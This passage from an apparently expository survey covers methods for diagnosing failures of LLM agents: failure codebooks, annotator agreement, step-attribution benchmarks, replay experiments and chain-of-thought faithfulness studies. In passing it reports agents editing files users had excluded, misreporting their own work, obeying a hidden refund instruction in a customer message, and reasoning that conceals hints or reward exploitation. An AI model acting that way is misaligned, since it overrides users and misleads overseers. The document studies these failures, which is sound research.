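"Context loss" is a more specific label, but it applies whenever the output conflicts with something established earlier, whether the agent forgot it or chose not to look back. Like the hypothetical thirty-turn rule for "lost context", it describes the conversation rather than the model's memory, so the 4.30% figure does not estimate how often agents forget.

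In this codebook, "misread developer intent" is a symptom, the second most common at 26.95%. In one case, a developer asked whether a web page could be paginated. The agent added infinite scrolling and called it pagination, and the developer then asked how to get to the next page. GPT-5.4 labelled the cause "underspecified instruction", which attributes the problem to the request. Many other codebooks would list the misreading itself as the cause. Anyone comparing the frequency of "misread intent" across studies first has to check whether each study used the label for a symptom or a cause.

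In another record, the evidence doesn't fully support the cause label. A developer asked an agent to deploy some code, and the agent joined two commands with "&&", which that version of the PowerShell command line doesn't accept. GPT-5.4 labelled the cause "default-driven override", presumably because "&&" is normal in the more common Bash shell. But the quoted turns contain no preference that the agent could have overridden, and they don't show whether the harness had specified which shell the agent was using. If it hadn't, the agent was missing information, and an engineer could fix the problem by adding one line to the prompt.

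Tang and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They instruct the model to prefer "cannot determine" to speculation about the agent's abilities, training or internal state. They write that the method "has a ceiling", and that raising it will take richer records, such as snapshots of the project. Snapshots should help most with faulty code and with agents that misreport their own work, because nearly half of the causes in each category are labelled "cannot determine". They would show an annotator the project's state when the agent acted, but not how the agent's model processed what it saw.

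### Fourteen failure modes

The best-known codebook for agent failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), covers systems where several agents work together. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. Six experts read 150 transcripts from five systems. The transcripts averaged over 15,000 lines, and each expert spent more than 20 hours on them. They identified 14 "failure modes" in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the work. Some modes, such as "step repetition", are plainly symptoms, while others, such as "loss of conversation history" and "information withholding", sound more like causes.

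MAST's reported kappa of 0.88 comes from three annotators who labelled 15 transcripts, five in each of three rounds. After each round, they discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. This is a sensible way to write a codebook, but it means the kappa measures agreement among people who had spent about ten hours discussing their differences. The kappa of 0.79 from a later round is a better guide to how consistently the labels can be applied to other systems, because that round used transcripts from two systems that were not used to develop the codebook.

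Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 model to label the full collection of more than 1,600 transcripts. Given only definitions of the failure modes, o1 matched the experts on 89% of decisions. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.58, because most modes are absent from most transcripts and chance agreement is therefore high. Adding worked examples raised agreement to 94% and kappa to 0.77.

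Cemri and colleagues recognise that similar behaviour can have different root causes, and they see this as a reason for fine-grained labels. When an agent acts without a fact it needed, another agent may have had the fact and not sent it, the agent may have received it and not used it, or the system may have dropped it from the context. Finer labels can help in a multi-agent system because the transcript includes the agents' messages to each other, so an annotator can check whether any of them sent the fact. But the annotator still can't see why the agent that had the fact didn't send it, or why the agent that received it didn't use it.

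In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), two models labelled the same 360 runs by robot teams. They agreed in 93% to 97% of cases on whether a piece of information was never shared, shared late, ignored, or contested and lost. But they agreed in only 80% of cases (kappa 0.17) on "wrong reasoning", which requires judging whether an agent combined the available evidence incorrectly.

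### The same labels in successful runs

Annotators usually read failed runs, so they learn how common a label is among failures. To know whether the label has anything to do with failing, they also need its rate among successes. Bayes' rule gives the relation in terms of odds, meaning the number of failures for each success:

odds of failure given the label = overall odds of failure × (rate in failures / rate in successes)

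If the two rates are equal, finding the label in a run tells an engineer nothing about whether the run failed.

Cemri and colleagues made this comparison for two software-writing systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT, without telling the labelling model which runs had succeeded. The results for five of the 14 modes are below.

| Failure mode | ChatDev successes | ChatDev failures | MetaGPT successes | MetaGPT failures |
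|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disobeyed task specification | 20.0% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| Step repetition | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 22.2% |
| No or incomplete verification | 10.0% | 10.0% | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Incorrect verification | 20.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% | 27.8% |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 0.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 11.1% |

ChatDev repeated steps in a fifth of its failed runs and in an equal share of its successful ones. An engineer who read only the failures might spend weeks trying to stop the repetition. In MetaGPT, disobeying the task specification was twice as common in successful runs as in failed ones.

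These counts are too small to show that disobedience helps. The percentages fit 10 successes and 20 failures for ChatDev and 12 successes and 18 failures for MetaGPT, so the 33.3% is four of MetaGPT's successes and the 16.7% is three of its failures. Cemri and colleagues also describe "unaware of termination conditions" as one of the more "fatal" modes because it appears almost exclusively in failed runs. If those counts are right, it occurred in four of 38 failures and none of 22 successes. Four labels assigned at random to the 60 runs would all land on failures about 15% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the mode is fatal, though it deserves a closer look.

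Even with more runs, a difference in rates could be misleading, because failed runs tend to involve harder tasks. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, found that failed runs were longer than successful ones for every coding agent they studied, by 14.0% to 111.9%. But tasks that agents rarely solved produced longer runs even when an agent did solve them, so length may partly reflect difficulty rather than cause failure. Labels such as "lost context" or "step repetition" could have the same problem, since both have more chances to occur in a long run.

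*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* studied groups of models that debate a question over several rounds. It labelled 500 debates that reached the right answer and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. But "premature consensus" appeared in 20% of successful debates and 71% of failed ones, and "persistent wrong framing" in 8% and 60%.

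Those large gaps may not explain why debates fail, because the researchers labelled failed and successful debates differently. For the failed debates, they asked a model to summarise the failure and propose between three and eight tags. For the successful ones, they hid the outcome and allowed the model to report no errors. They acknowledge the difference and interpret only the large gaps. The definition of "persistent wrong framing" also partly overlaps with failure, since a group that keeps a wrong framing to the end will nearly always give a wrong answer.

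For a different purpose, the same researchers assembled 152 pairs of debates, each pair on the same question, with one debate ending correctly and the other incorrectly. A model that didn't know the outcomes found premature consensus in 134 of the 304 debates, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect ones. The datasets and the exact definition had also changed somewhat, so it isn't clear how much of the original gap came from the labelling and how much from the difficulty of the questions. But this comparison is fairer, and in it premature consensus barely distinguished failure from success. The researchers advise against treating their labels as "single ground-truth causal explanations".

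### Repairs that need no mechanism

An engineer can use a label to find where to intervene, even if the label explains little. ChatDev simulates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer. While labelling its runs, Cemri and colleagues noticed that the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive had agreed. The label for this in their codebook is "disobey role specification".

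They tried two repairs to ChatDev without changing its underlying model. In one, they rewrote the role instructions so that only the senior agent could end a discussion, and told the reviewing agents to pay more attention to edge cases. In the other, they replaced the single pass through fixed stages with a loop that ended when the chief technology officer agent accepted all the reviews or the system reached a maximum number of rounds. ChatDev originally solved 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0%), compared with 11 (34.4%) with the new instructions and 13 (40.6%) with the new workflow. On HumanEval, an easier and more established programming test, its success rate rose from 89.6% to 90.3% with the new instructions and 91.5% with the new workflow.

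They also repaired a system that solves maths problems, built with the AG2 framework, and tested it six times on 200 problems. A clearer prompt with a section on checking the answer raised GPT-4's score from 84.75% to 89.75%. Splitting the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier gave 85.50%, which was not a significant improvement. With GPT-4o, each change added between four and five points.

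Taking away the product officer's power to end discussions early did not require knowing why it did so. Similarly, a verification step can catch an error whatever computation produced it. For the forbidden file, the obvious repair is a rule in the harness that blocks writes to any file the user has excluded. One can arrive at this rule from the symptom label "edited a forbidden file" alone, and it would work whatever mechanism caused the edit.

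For the same reason, a successful repair of this kind doesn't reveal the cause. Cemri and colleagues list three possible causes when a system disobeys its task specification: the system's design, a poor prompt from the user, and the model's limits. In one case, ChatDev wrote a Wordle game with a fixed list of words. It did so again after a more explicit prompt ruled out a fixed list, which makes a poor prompt a less likely cause. Cemri and colleagues take this as a sign that the system's design is at fault, but a weakness in the model would produce the same result.

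The labels' contribution to the gains is also uncertain, because Cemri and colleagues compared the repaired systems with the originals and not with systems improved without the codebook. An experienced engineer might have added a verification step anyway. The researchers describe the gains as less than substantial and think reliable systems will need deeper changes.

Counts of symptoms also help teams set priorities. Tang and colleagues found that broken constraints made up 49.49% of the failures in command-line sessions and 32.26% in sessions inside a code editor, while faulty code was nearly three times as common in the editor. The two settings differ in their agents and tasks, so the setting itself may not explain these gaps. A team building a command-line agent should still probably work on constraints first.

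### Questions about the agent's understanding

Some codebooks include direct questions about the agent's inner state. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) labelled 170 failed runs. For each run, they assigned one of nine "root-cause categories" to the step after which the run could no longer recover. To make the choice more objective, they wrote a checklist of yes/no questions for each category.

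Annotators can answer many of the checklist's questions from the transcript. For "invalid invocation", they check whether the tool explicitly reported an error such as a missing field or a malformed query. For "system failure", they look for a signal such as a timeout or a refused connection. But for "intent–plan misalignment", they have to decide whether the problem is "due to misunderstanding of intent/constraints", and for "instruction/plan adherence failure", whether the agent's own intent matched the user's goal.

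The billing.py edit could be labelled "intent–plan misalignment", because the agent violated a key constraint, or "instruction/plan adherence failure", because the agent had all the information it needed and did something the user had ruled out. The choice depends on whether the agent misunderstood the restriction or understood it and deviated anyway. Barke and colleagues suggest checking whether the plan itself was correct. If the agent's to-do list included "optimise billing.py", the plan was wrong, but any of the three suggested mechanisms could have led the agent to write that item.

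Three annotators categorised 30 runs in much the same way, with a mean kappa of 0.89 across all nine categories. "Intent–plan misalignment" accounts for about 10 of the 125 runs in the three groups that supplied the sample, so a typical sample of 30 would include only two or three. The overall kappa could therefore be very high even if the annotators often disagreed about misunderstanding. If they did agree about it, they may only have shared a view of what misunderstanding looks like in an agent's behaviour.

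The codebook of Tang and colleagues has a similar feature, despite its warnings against speculation. "Scope overreach" applies when the agent "knew what was requested but chose to do more than asked". An annotator can see that the agent did more than asked, but the label also claims that the agent knew this and chose it. Removing those claims would lose nothing useful, because "the agent took an action outside the request" would select nearly the same records and let engineers count the same problem.

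### Models as annotators

Barke and colleagues had people label the runs, which took 20 minutes or more each, and then tested whether models could do the same. Given only the transcript and the list of categories, GPT-5 chose the human annotators' category for 30.8% of failed retail-service runs, 58.7% of runs that diagnosed incidents in cloud services, and 35.6% of web and file tasks. OpenAI's o3 and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 also differed from the annotators about half the time or more in most settings. Newer models may well do better.

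On the retail runs, even with the checklist, GPT-5 correctly labelled 75.0% of the failures that people had called "instruction/plan adherence failure" but only 5.6% of those they had called "intent–plan misalignment". Barke and colleagues concluded that GPT-5 was using the adherence label as a catch-all. In the study of coding sessions, failures may have ended up in the residual category for a similar reason, since almost any disappointing run breaks some instruction.

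Better evidence helped with some labels. AgentRx, the software the paper is named after, generates specific checks from the tool descriptions, the company's policy and the run so far. In one run, an agent reported that 11 T-shirt options were available, so AgentRx wrote a check that recounted the options in the tool's output. When GPT-5 received a log of the failed checks as well as the checklist, its accuracy on "intent–plan misalignment" rose to 61.1%. With or without the log, GPT-5 never correctly identified "under-specified user intent", although people had assigned that label to a third of the retail failures. These scores also measure how well the model reproduced human labels, not whether the agents had misunderstood anything.

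Do and colleagues found a similar division when they compared three models with the majority vote of three human annotators on 200 runs. The models agreed well with people on concrete matters, such as which files an agent had read. They had more trouble judging whether an agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking everything it did across a long log.

Some researchers have a model draft the labels but leave the final decision to people. In *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels, with supporting evidence, for each of 1,794 coding runs, and human annotators reviewed the whole run before finalizing them. Two annotators independently reviewed every failed run, and kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across the main labels. This is much more careful than accepting the model's labels without review. But if both annotators started from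 the same draft, they may sometimes have agreed because neither thought of an alternative.

A labelling model can also consistently detect something other than its intended target. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examined a model that was supposed to flag false statements by agents working in a team. The model had also flagged agents that only reported a teammate's false statement. Three other models labelled 10,992 items, distinguishing what an agent asserted from what it mentioned. Their "mentioned" label agreed with the original flags at a kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.36 to 0.41 for their "asserted" labels. The original model had mostly been detecting mentions, so it could attribute a teammate's mistake to the agent that caught it.

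The most thorough recent test concerns a label close to "lost context". In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) tried to measure how often models solving maths problems notice a necessary detail, such as a rate that changes partway through, and then drop or misuse it. Claude Sonnet 5 checked 2,316 solutions by twelve models in eleven languages for this error, which Beesetty called "compositional collapse", and native speakers then judged 179 of them. The native speakers and Sonnet 5 agreed almost perfectly on whether the final answer was right (kappa 0.93), but little better than chance on whether a wrong answer showed compositional collapse (kappa 0.09).

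People could apply the label fairly consistently. When a second group of native speakers judged the same solutions, the two groups agreed at a kappa of 0.66, excluding the cases that the second group found unclear. Beesetty then gave Sonnet 5 the instructions that the people had received, which had a narrower definition and a worked example. Its agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64. Most of the disagreement had therefore come from the original prompt, but Beesetty found the problem by comparing the model's labels with people's.

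The reported frequencies were even less stable. Sonnet 5 recorded the evidence for each type of error separately, and a program then tested the types in a fixed order and assigned the first that matched. Half of the failures had evidence for more than one type. Compositional collapse accounted for between 26.4% and 76.4% of all failures, depending on the order of the tests. Swapping two of the tests changed the most common type of failure for eleven of the twelve models. Other studies that choose a single label this way could have the same problem, and rerunning their programs with the tests in a different order would show whether they do.

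Beesetty also examined why Sonnet 5, with its original prompt, found compositional collapse 1.81 times as often as the first group of native speakers did. Much of the excess came from one pair of problems, where the ratio was more than four. The Bengali and Chinese translations of those problems left out a clause that the reference answer depended on. The models solved the problems as translated, but Sonnet 5 recorded the missing clause as a failure in their reasoning.

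## Finding the step that made a run fail

An engineer who knows which step made a run fail can restart the agent from just before it, or change the prompt or tool the agent was using at that step. People often try to identify the step by reading the transcript, and a replay can test their answers.

The best-known test of whether readers can find the step that made a run fail is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems. The task is to read a transcript and name the agent and the step responsible for the failure. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the correct answer as the earliest "decisive error", meaning a step where a correct action would have led the run to succeed. This is a claim about what would have happened in a different run, but the annotators did not rerun anything to check it. They read the transcripts separately and settled their disagreements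 by discussion.

Models did badly on this task at first. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best early method named the labelled step in only 14.2% of runs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports much better results for recent commercial models. GPT-5.6 Terra found the labelled step in 52.38% of the runs by automatically generated systems, which average nine steps. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the longer runs by a hand-built system, which average 29 steps, with 39.29%. These percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 and 28 runs, so the lower one would be 11 runs out of 28. Naming the agent was easier, and Claude Opus 5 named the right one in 82.14% of the longer runs, but an agent may act many times in a run, so naming it may not identify the step.

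### Doubtful labels

A model can score low because it missed the failing step or because the label is wrong. Ma and colleagues reviewed the labels of 29 Who&When runs on tasks from GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, and considered 14 of them uncertain. GPT-5 matched 7% of the uncertain labels and 53% of the others. The older GPT-4o matched 24% and 44%. The groups are so small that one run changes a percentage by about seven points. Ma and colleagues began to doubt the labels while comparing them with the models' answers, so they may have checked the labels that the models missed most closely. That would exaggerate the gap.

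Ma and colleagues' reasons for doubt are still convincing. In nine of the 14 runs, the system attempted the task several times, making different mistakes each time. One run contained four attempts to find a web page, the first by scrolling and the second with a calendar. In five runs, two agents were at fault. For example, the orchestrator, which directs the other agents, told the web-browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven runs, some of which are also counted above, Ma and colleagues could find no clear error at the labelled step.

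*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a fault in the same benchmark that is unrelated to the agents' decisions. In 26 of the 58 runs by the hand-built system, the model provider's content filter rejected a call from the orchestrator, the run crashed, and the experiment script printed a final answer that no agent had produced. For 25 of these runs, the annotators had blamed the orchestrator four times and another agent 21 times. Some of those agents may well have made mistakes earlier, but the wrong answer came from the script, and correcting an agent's step would not have rescued the run if the filter had still rejected the call.

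Experts disagree about which steps caused a failure, even when they work carefully. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experienced AI engineers hired for a benchmark called MP-Bench read 289 runs and marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure. They spent about half an hour on each of the longer runs. Of the steps marked by at least one engineer, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. The pair of engineers who disagreed most did so in about 60% of cases.

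Much of this disagreement is legitimate, according to In and colleagues, because experts can have different ideas of a good strategy. If one expert expects the system to search the web first and another accepts starting with code, they will find the first mistake in different places. On this view, Who&When made models look worse than they are because it counted only one answer as correct.

To show this, In and colleagues ran each model three times on every transcript and ranked the steps by how often the model flagged them. They compared this ranking with one based on how many experts marked each step. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the steps marked by the most experts are near the top of the model's ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the longer runs, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking, and 0.79 on the shorter ones, compared with 0.31.

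The complaint about scoring is fair, since a model that picks a step marked by two of three experts shouldn't get zero. But a high score on MP-Bench only means that a model picks much the same steps as experts do. Experts can reasonably differ about strategy, but whether correcting a given step would have rescued the run depends on how the agent would have behaved afterwards. There may be more than one step where a correction would have worked, and these may not include the steps that most readers notice.

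### Hypothesis, edit, replay, verdict

Ma and colleagues built DoVer, short for "do-then-verify", to test diagnoses instead of comparing them with labels. They used it mainly on Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator makes a plan and gives instructions to other agents, such as WebSurfer, which browses the web.

DoVer uses GPT-4o to divide a failed run into attempts, with a new attempt starting wherever the system made a new plan. For each attempt, GPT-4o identifies a suspected step and gives a reason. DoVer then tests this hypothesis by rewriting either the plan or the orchestrator's instruction at that step. It restores the system to its state just before the step, applies the edit and lets the agents continue. It does this three times because the same edit may work once and fail the next time.

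DoVer counts a hypothesis as validated if at least two of the three replays succeed. Otherwise, GPT-5 judges whether the agents carried out the edit and how much further they got than before, measured by up to five milestones from a human solution. If they carried out the edit in at least two replays and got at least one milestone further, the hypothesis is partially validated. If they carried it out but made less progress, it is refuted. DoVer classifies all other cases as inconclusive.

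| Tasks | Hypotheses | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, web research | 72 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| Who&When, GAIA | 99 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |

Over half of the hypotheses, 123 of 234, were inconclusive, mostly because the agents did not follow the edited instructions. DoVer could change the orchestrator's words but not the other agents' abilities. In one run, the system had to find a paper linked at the bottom of an online article. DoVer edited the instructions so that WebSurfer would jump straight to the foot of the page, but it had no tool for that and scrolled down by one screen. Ma and colleagues then gave it such a tool and improved its handling of PDF files. With these changes, DoVer's edits could solve this case and two others that had been inconclusive, which shows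 that limitations in the harness were at least part of the cause in those runs.

One of the refuted hypotheses concerned a run on a question about Tri-Rail, a commuter railway in Florida. The system had to find out when the train that carried the most passengers on 27 May 2019 was due to arrive in Pompano Beach. The hypothesis was that the run failed because WebSurfer could not find a data file, but WebSurfer had already opened that file. With the edited instruction to open the file, WebSurfer did so, and the run failed again.

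Ma and colleagues were right to reject this diagnosis, although a careful reader could have done so from the transcript alone. A failed edit is weaker evidence against a more plausible diagnosis, because a different correction at the same step might have worked. This is Duhem's problem again, since the replay tests the diagnosis and the chosen edit together.

A successful replay can also mislead, because a clear new instruction may make up for a mistake made elsewhere, and DoVer would still count the hypothesis as validated. DoVer also does not compare edited replays with unedited ones. As in the Bayes calculation for the forbidden file, a success supports the diagnosis only to the extent that it would have been less likely if the diagnosis were false.

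### Allowing for luck

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much runs vary when nobody repairs anything. They collected 536 failures by three multi-agent systems on web tasks and reran the tasks from the start. The same failure recurred only 67.97% of the time. Yet complete reruns, even with criticism of the previous answer, succeeded within three attempts for at most 6.90% of the failures, so when the original failure disappeared, a different one usually replaced it. A developer who changes a prompt and sees that an agent no longer makes a particular mistake could easily mistake chance for the effect of the new prompt.

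*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) controls for the possibility that a rerun would have succeeded without any correction. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The researchers restore the run to that step, apply the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. They also replay the agent's own action at the same step five times, and subtract the success rate of these replays from the success rate with the replacement. They remove any free-text explanation from the replacement action so that the diagnosing model can't coach the agent.

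On 62 failures in a simulated online shop, the best of 13 models raised the agents' success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the control, though the leading models were too close to rank. This is good evidence that models can find useful places to intervene. Canale and Soulis point out that such a place doesn't have to be the earliest cause, since a later action can sometimes undo an earlier mistake. They also cite an analysis of existing benchmarks in which always naming the last step matched the label 67% to 96% of the time. This rule did little better than chance on failures where replay could confirm the decisive step.

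Methods described as counterfactual sometimes predict the result of a change instead of running it. In CausalFlow, a model proposes up to three corrections for each step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them turns failure into success. Bonagiri and colleagues report repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). They ran the corrected code for the 201 repairs to computer programs. For the other 354, which were on maths problems, web questions and medical research tasks, a model predicted the outcome of the correction. These predictions may often be right, but each is another judgement by a reader.

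*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tests a step without proposing a correction. It keeps everything before the step fixed, has the same model choose again at that step, and runs the agent forward many times. If bad outcomes become rarer, the original choice mattered. Suppose a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The refund is the visible mistake, but the agent had already decided to issue it in the previous step.

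Choosing again at an early step also changes every later choice, so even the harmless order lookup can seem to affect the outcome. Shah therefore looks for the latest step where choosing again still makes a clear difference, which in the refund case is the decision.

Some failures need two mistakes. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when the model chooses again. Both went wrong in the recorded run. Choosing again at only one of them lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0.3, so each step appears to account for 0.7 of the failure and the two together for 1.4. But choosing again at both lowers it only from 1 to 0.09, a drop of 0.91. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a shared result, averages what each step contributes with and without the other mistake in place:

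½ × (0.30 − 0.09) + ½ × (1.00 − 0.30) = 0.455

The two shares now add up to 0.91. Shah's software estimated them as 0.44 and 0.45 in an artificial example with this structure. This is a useful check on the arithmetic, but Shah validated the method only on artificial examples, where the right answer was known.

### The chance of success at every step

A much larger experiment applied a similar idea to real coding agents. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, took failed runs on software repair tasks, restarted the agent from many points in each run, and counted how often it went on to succeed. If V(t) is the probability of success after step t, then the damage done at step t is

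Δ(t) = V(t − 1) − V(t)

For a failed run, the values of Δ add up to the agent's chance of success at the start. Shen and colleagues built such curves for 47 failed runs of their main agent, using an average of 331 restarts per run. In one run, a file search at the sixth step led the agent to the wrong part of the program. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from just before the search and in none from just after it. The largest drop often came at a harmless-looking step like this one, where the agent was only reading but drew the wrong conclusion.

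Four models read the same runs and named the first mistake in each. In 66% of the answers that named a step, the agent's chance of success had not fallen at that step. Only 7 of 188 answers picked the step with the largest drop. A person with a software background also labelled some of the runs. Shen and colleagues tested ten of the steps this person picked and found no drop at five of them. The newest models reported a mistake in eight of ten runs that had succeeded.

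The labels did badly, but the figure of 7 in 188 overstates how badly. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually over many steps, and no single step accounted for half of the loss. In such runs, the largest drop is hard to find by any method. When Shen and colleagues simulated their own full procedure, it picked the exact step only 28% of the time.

This measure can also miss a step that fits the definition in Who&When. A drop in V shows how much worse the agent's action was than what the same agent usually does at that point. If the agent nearly always makes the same mistake there, its chance of success is already low before the step and barely falls afterwards. Correcting the mistake might still rescue the run every time, and then a reader who named that step would be right by that definition. Shah's method has the same limit, because a model that chooses again may repeat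 the mistake.

The curves are clearly more useful than the labels for deciding when to restart an agent. Shen and colleagues used the curves to estimate that restarting at the best point would raise the success rate on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting where a model had placed the mistake would lower the rate slightly, partly because some of these restarts would interrupt runs that were going well.

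### Planted errors

Researchers can avoid disputes over which step made a run fail by inserting the error themselves. For the benchmark *Who&When Pro*, researchers started with successful runs, replayed each one exactly up to a chosen step, and inserted an error there. They kept the new run only if it failed. This produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 existing benchmarks. *ReCast* (2026), which uses the text-only runs to train its own method, reports that each one is labelled with the responsible agent, the decisive step and one of 18 types of error.

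These step labels have much better support than those in the original Who&When, because the run was going correctly until the researchers inserted an error. The labels could still be wrong, since an agent that continues from the inserted error could fail for an unrelated reason. The inserted errors may also differ from the ones agents make unprompted, so a method that finds an obviously wrong tool call might still miss the file search in Shen and colleagues' example.

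The error types need more caution than the steps. If the researchers inserted a plan that misstates the user's request, "misread intent" would accurately describe the plan, and correcting the plan would save the run, but no model would have misread anything. A reader who gives the right label has only recognised a kind of text. Planted errors therefore cannot show whether an agent's own bad plan came from a misreading.

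### Restoring the same state

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (November 2026) proposed a standard for claims that an agent failed because of something in its history. "Lost context" is often such a claim. They want researchers to restore the agent to the exact state it had reached, change only the part of the history blamed for the failure, and let the same agent continue. Researchers could still label transcripts in bulk, as long as they had checked their labelling method against a representative set of cases tested this way.

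Pakhomov and Nijkamp list four ways to change a history: repair an error, insert an error, attribute the same words to a different speaker, or replace a passage with neutral text of the same length. In the billing.py run, an engineer could use the last method on many of the turns after the user's restriction, leaving the files as they were at turn forty. The restriction would be just as far back, but anything in those turns that had pushed the agent towards billing.py would be gone. If the agent now left the file alone, the restriction's distance by itself would be a poor explanation for the failure.

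Such tests depend on restoring the state accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that none of the replay methods they reviewed, including DoVer, Causal Agent Replay and *Who&When Pro*, reported the accuracy measurements needed to support its claims. They then tested their own snapshots of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. A fixed script chose every action, so a model's unpredictability could not cause any differences. The restored snapshots matched the saved ones byte for byte, but when the tools had a 5% chance of failing, 9 of 24 restored runs continued differently from the original. At a 20% chance, 20 of 24 did.

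The restored runs differed from the original because the snapshots did not record the environment's position in the list of pseudo-random numbers it uses to determine which tool calls fail. The original run carried on from the middle of the list, while the restored run started again at the top, so different calls failed. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with one another because they all started from the same wrong place, so comparing the copies would have suggested that the replay was perfect. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position in the list as well, every restored run matched the original.

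None of these differences changed a final grade, because the script retried each failed call until it worked or ran out of attempts. An agent run by a language model might change its plan after a failed call, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test that. Given their finding, researchers should check a restored run against the original before attributing a difference in outcome to an edit. The finding doesn't overturn the results from DoVer or the other methods.

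Exact replay may be impossible with a commercial model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a model hosted by another company, and none of the four pairs of replies they could compare matched. With such models, researchers have to run many replays with and without the change and compare the success rates.

### Probing the model that reads the transcript

Zheng and colleagues instead looked for the failing step in the activations of a model reading the transcript. They gave Who&When transcripts to seven small open-weight models and recorded the activations at the end of each step. They trained a probe to tell the labelled failing step from the others. On a new transcript, they took the step the probe scored highest as the failing one.

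The probes did much better than the models' written answers. On the shorter runs, Qwen 7B named the labelled step 14.29% of the time with the best of three prompting methods, while a probe on its activations found it 47.62% of the time. On the longer runs, the figures were 7.14% and 28.57%, or two and eight runs out of 28. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

That name is accurate only if the labels are correct. Zheng and colleagues trained the probes on the labels in Who&When, including those for its hand-built runs, many of which ended in the content-filter crash. The prompted models were not trained on these labels. A probe can learn the annotators' habits, such as a tendency to blame a certain agent or an early step, and then predict their labels without any information about what caused the failure. A useful comparison would be a classifier given only each step's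 position and the agent's name. If it did nearly as well as the probe, the activations would add little to those two features.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the models could use the information. They looked for attention heads (components that draw on earlier parts of the text) that tended to focus on the labelled step. They then intervened in other heads to push the model's answer towards the step that the first group focused on. For all seven models, this found the labelled step more often than the best prompting method did, on both shorter and longer runs. The signal can therefore improve a model's own answers as well as a separate classifier's. But the researchers used the same labels to help choose the heads, so the result is still evidence about predicting what annotators wrote.

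The activations also come from a model that reads about the failure afterwards, rather than from the agent that failed. Even a perfect probe of that model would only locate the agent's mistake, not explain why the agent made it.

Replay has a similar limit. Suppose an engineer restores the billing.py run at turn 23 and deletes "optimise billing.py" from the agent's to-do list. The agent then edits the file in only one of ten replays, compared with nine of ten when the item is left in. This would show that the item was a cause of the edit, and it would be much stronger evidence that turn 23 was the failing step than any reader's label. But any of the three suggested mechanisms could have led the agent to write that item, and deleting it would work equally well in all three cases. Replay can therefore verify the failing step without identifying the mechanism behind it.

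## The model's own explanation as evidence

Annotators who can't see inside a model often rely on what it writes about its reasons. Suppose that just before editing billing.py, the agent had written in its visible reasoning, "The user ruled out a rewrite, but adding a cache isn't a rewrite." Most annotators would quote this and choose "misread intent". If the user had instead asked about the edit afterwards and the agent had replied that it had lost track of the instruction, the same annotators might choose "lost context".

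The sentence about the cache could have helped cause the edit, because the model wrote it in its reasoning before the edit, and everything a model writes becomes input for what it writes next. The apology came after the edit and can't have caused it. Either statement supports its label only if it is faithful, meaning it names the factors that produced the behaviour. A plausible explanation may not be faithful, so researchers test explanations in cases where they already know one of the factors.

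### Planting a hint

The easiest way for researchers to know a factor behind a model's answer is to add it themselves. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the first option was always correct. The models then favoured the first option in new questions, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). When such a bias led models to a wrong answer, they wrote detailed reasoning in support of that answer without mentioning the bias.

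In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method, using six kinds of hint, to reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's only 39%. When models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

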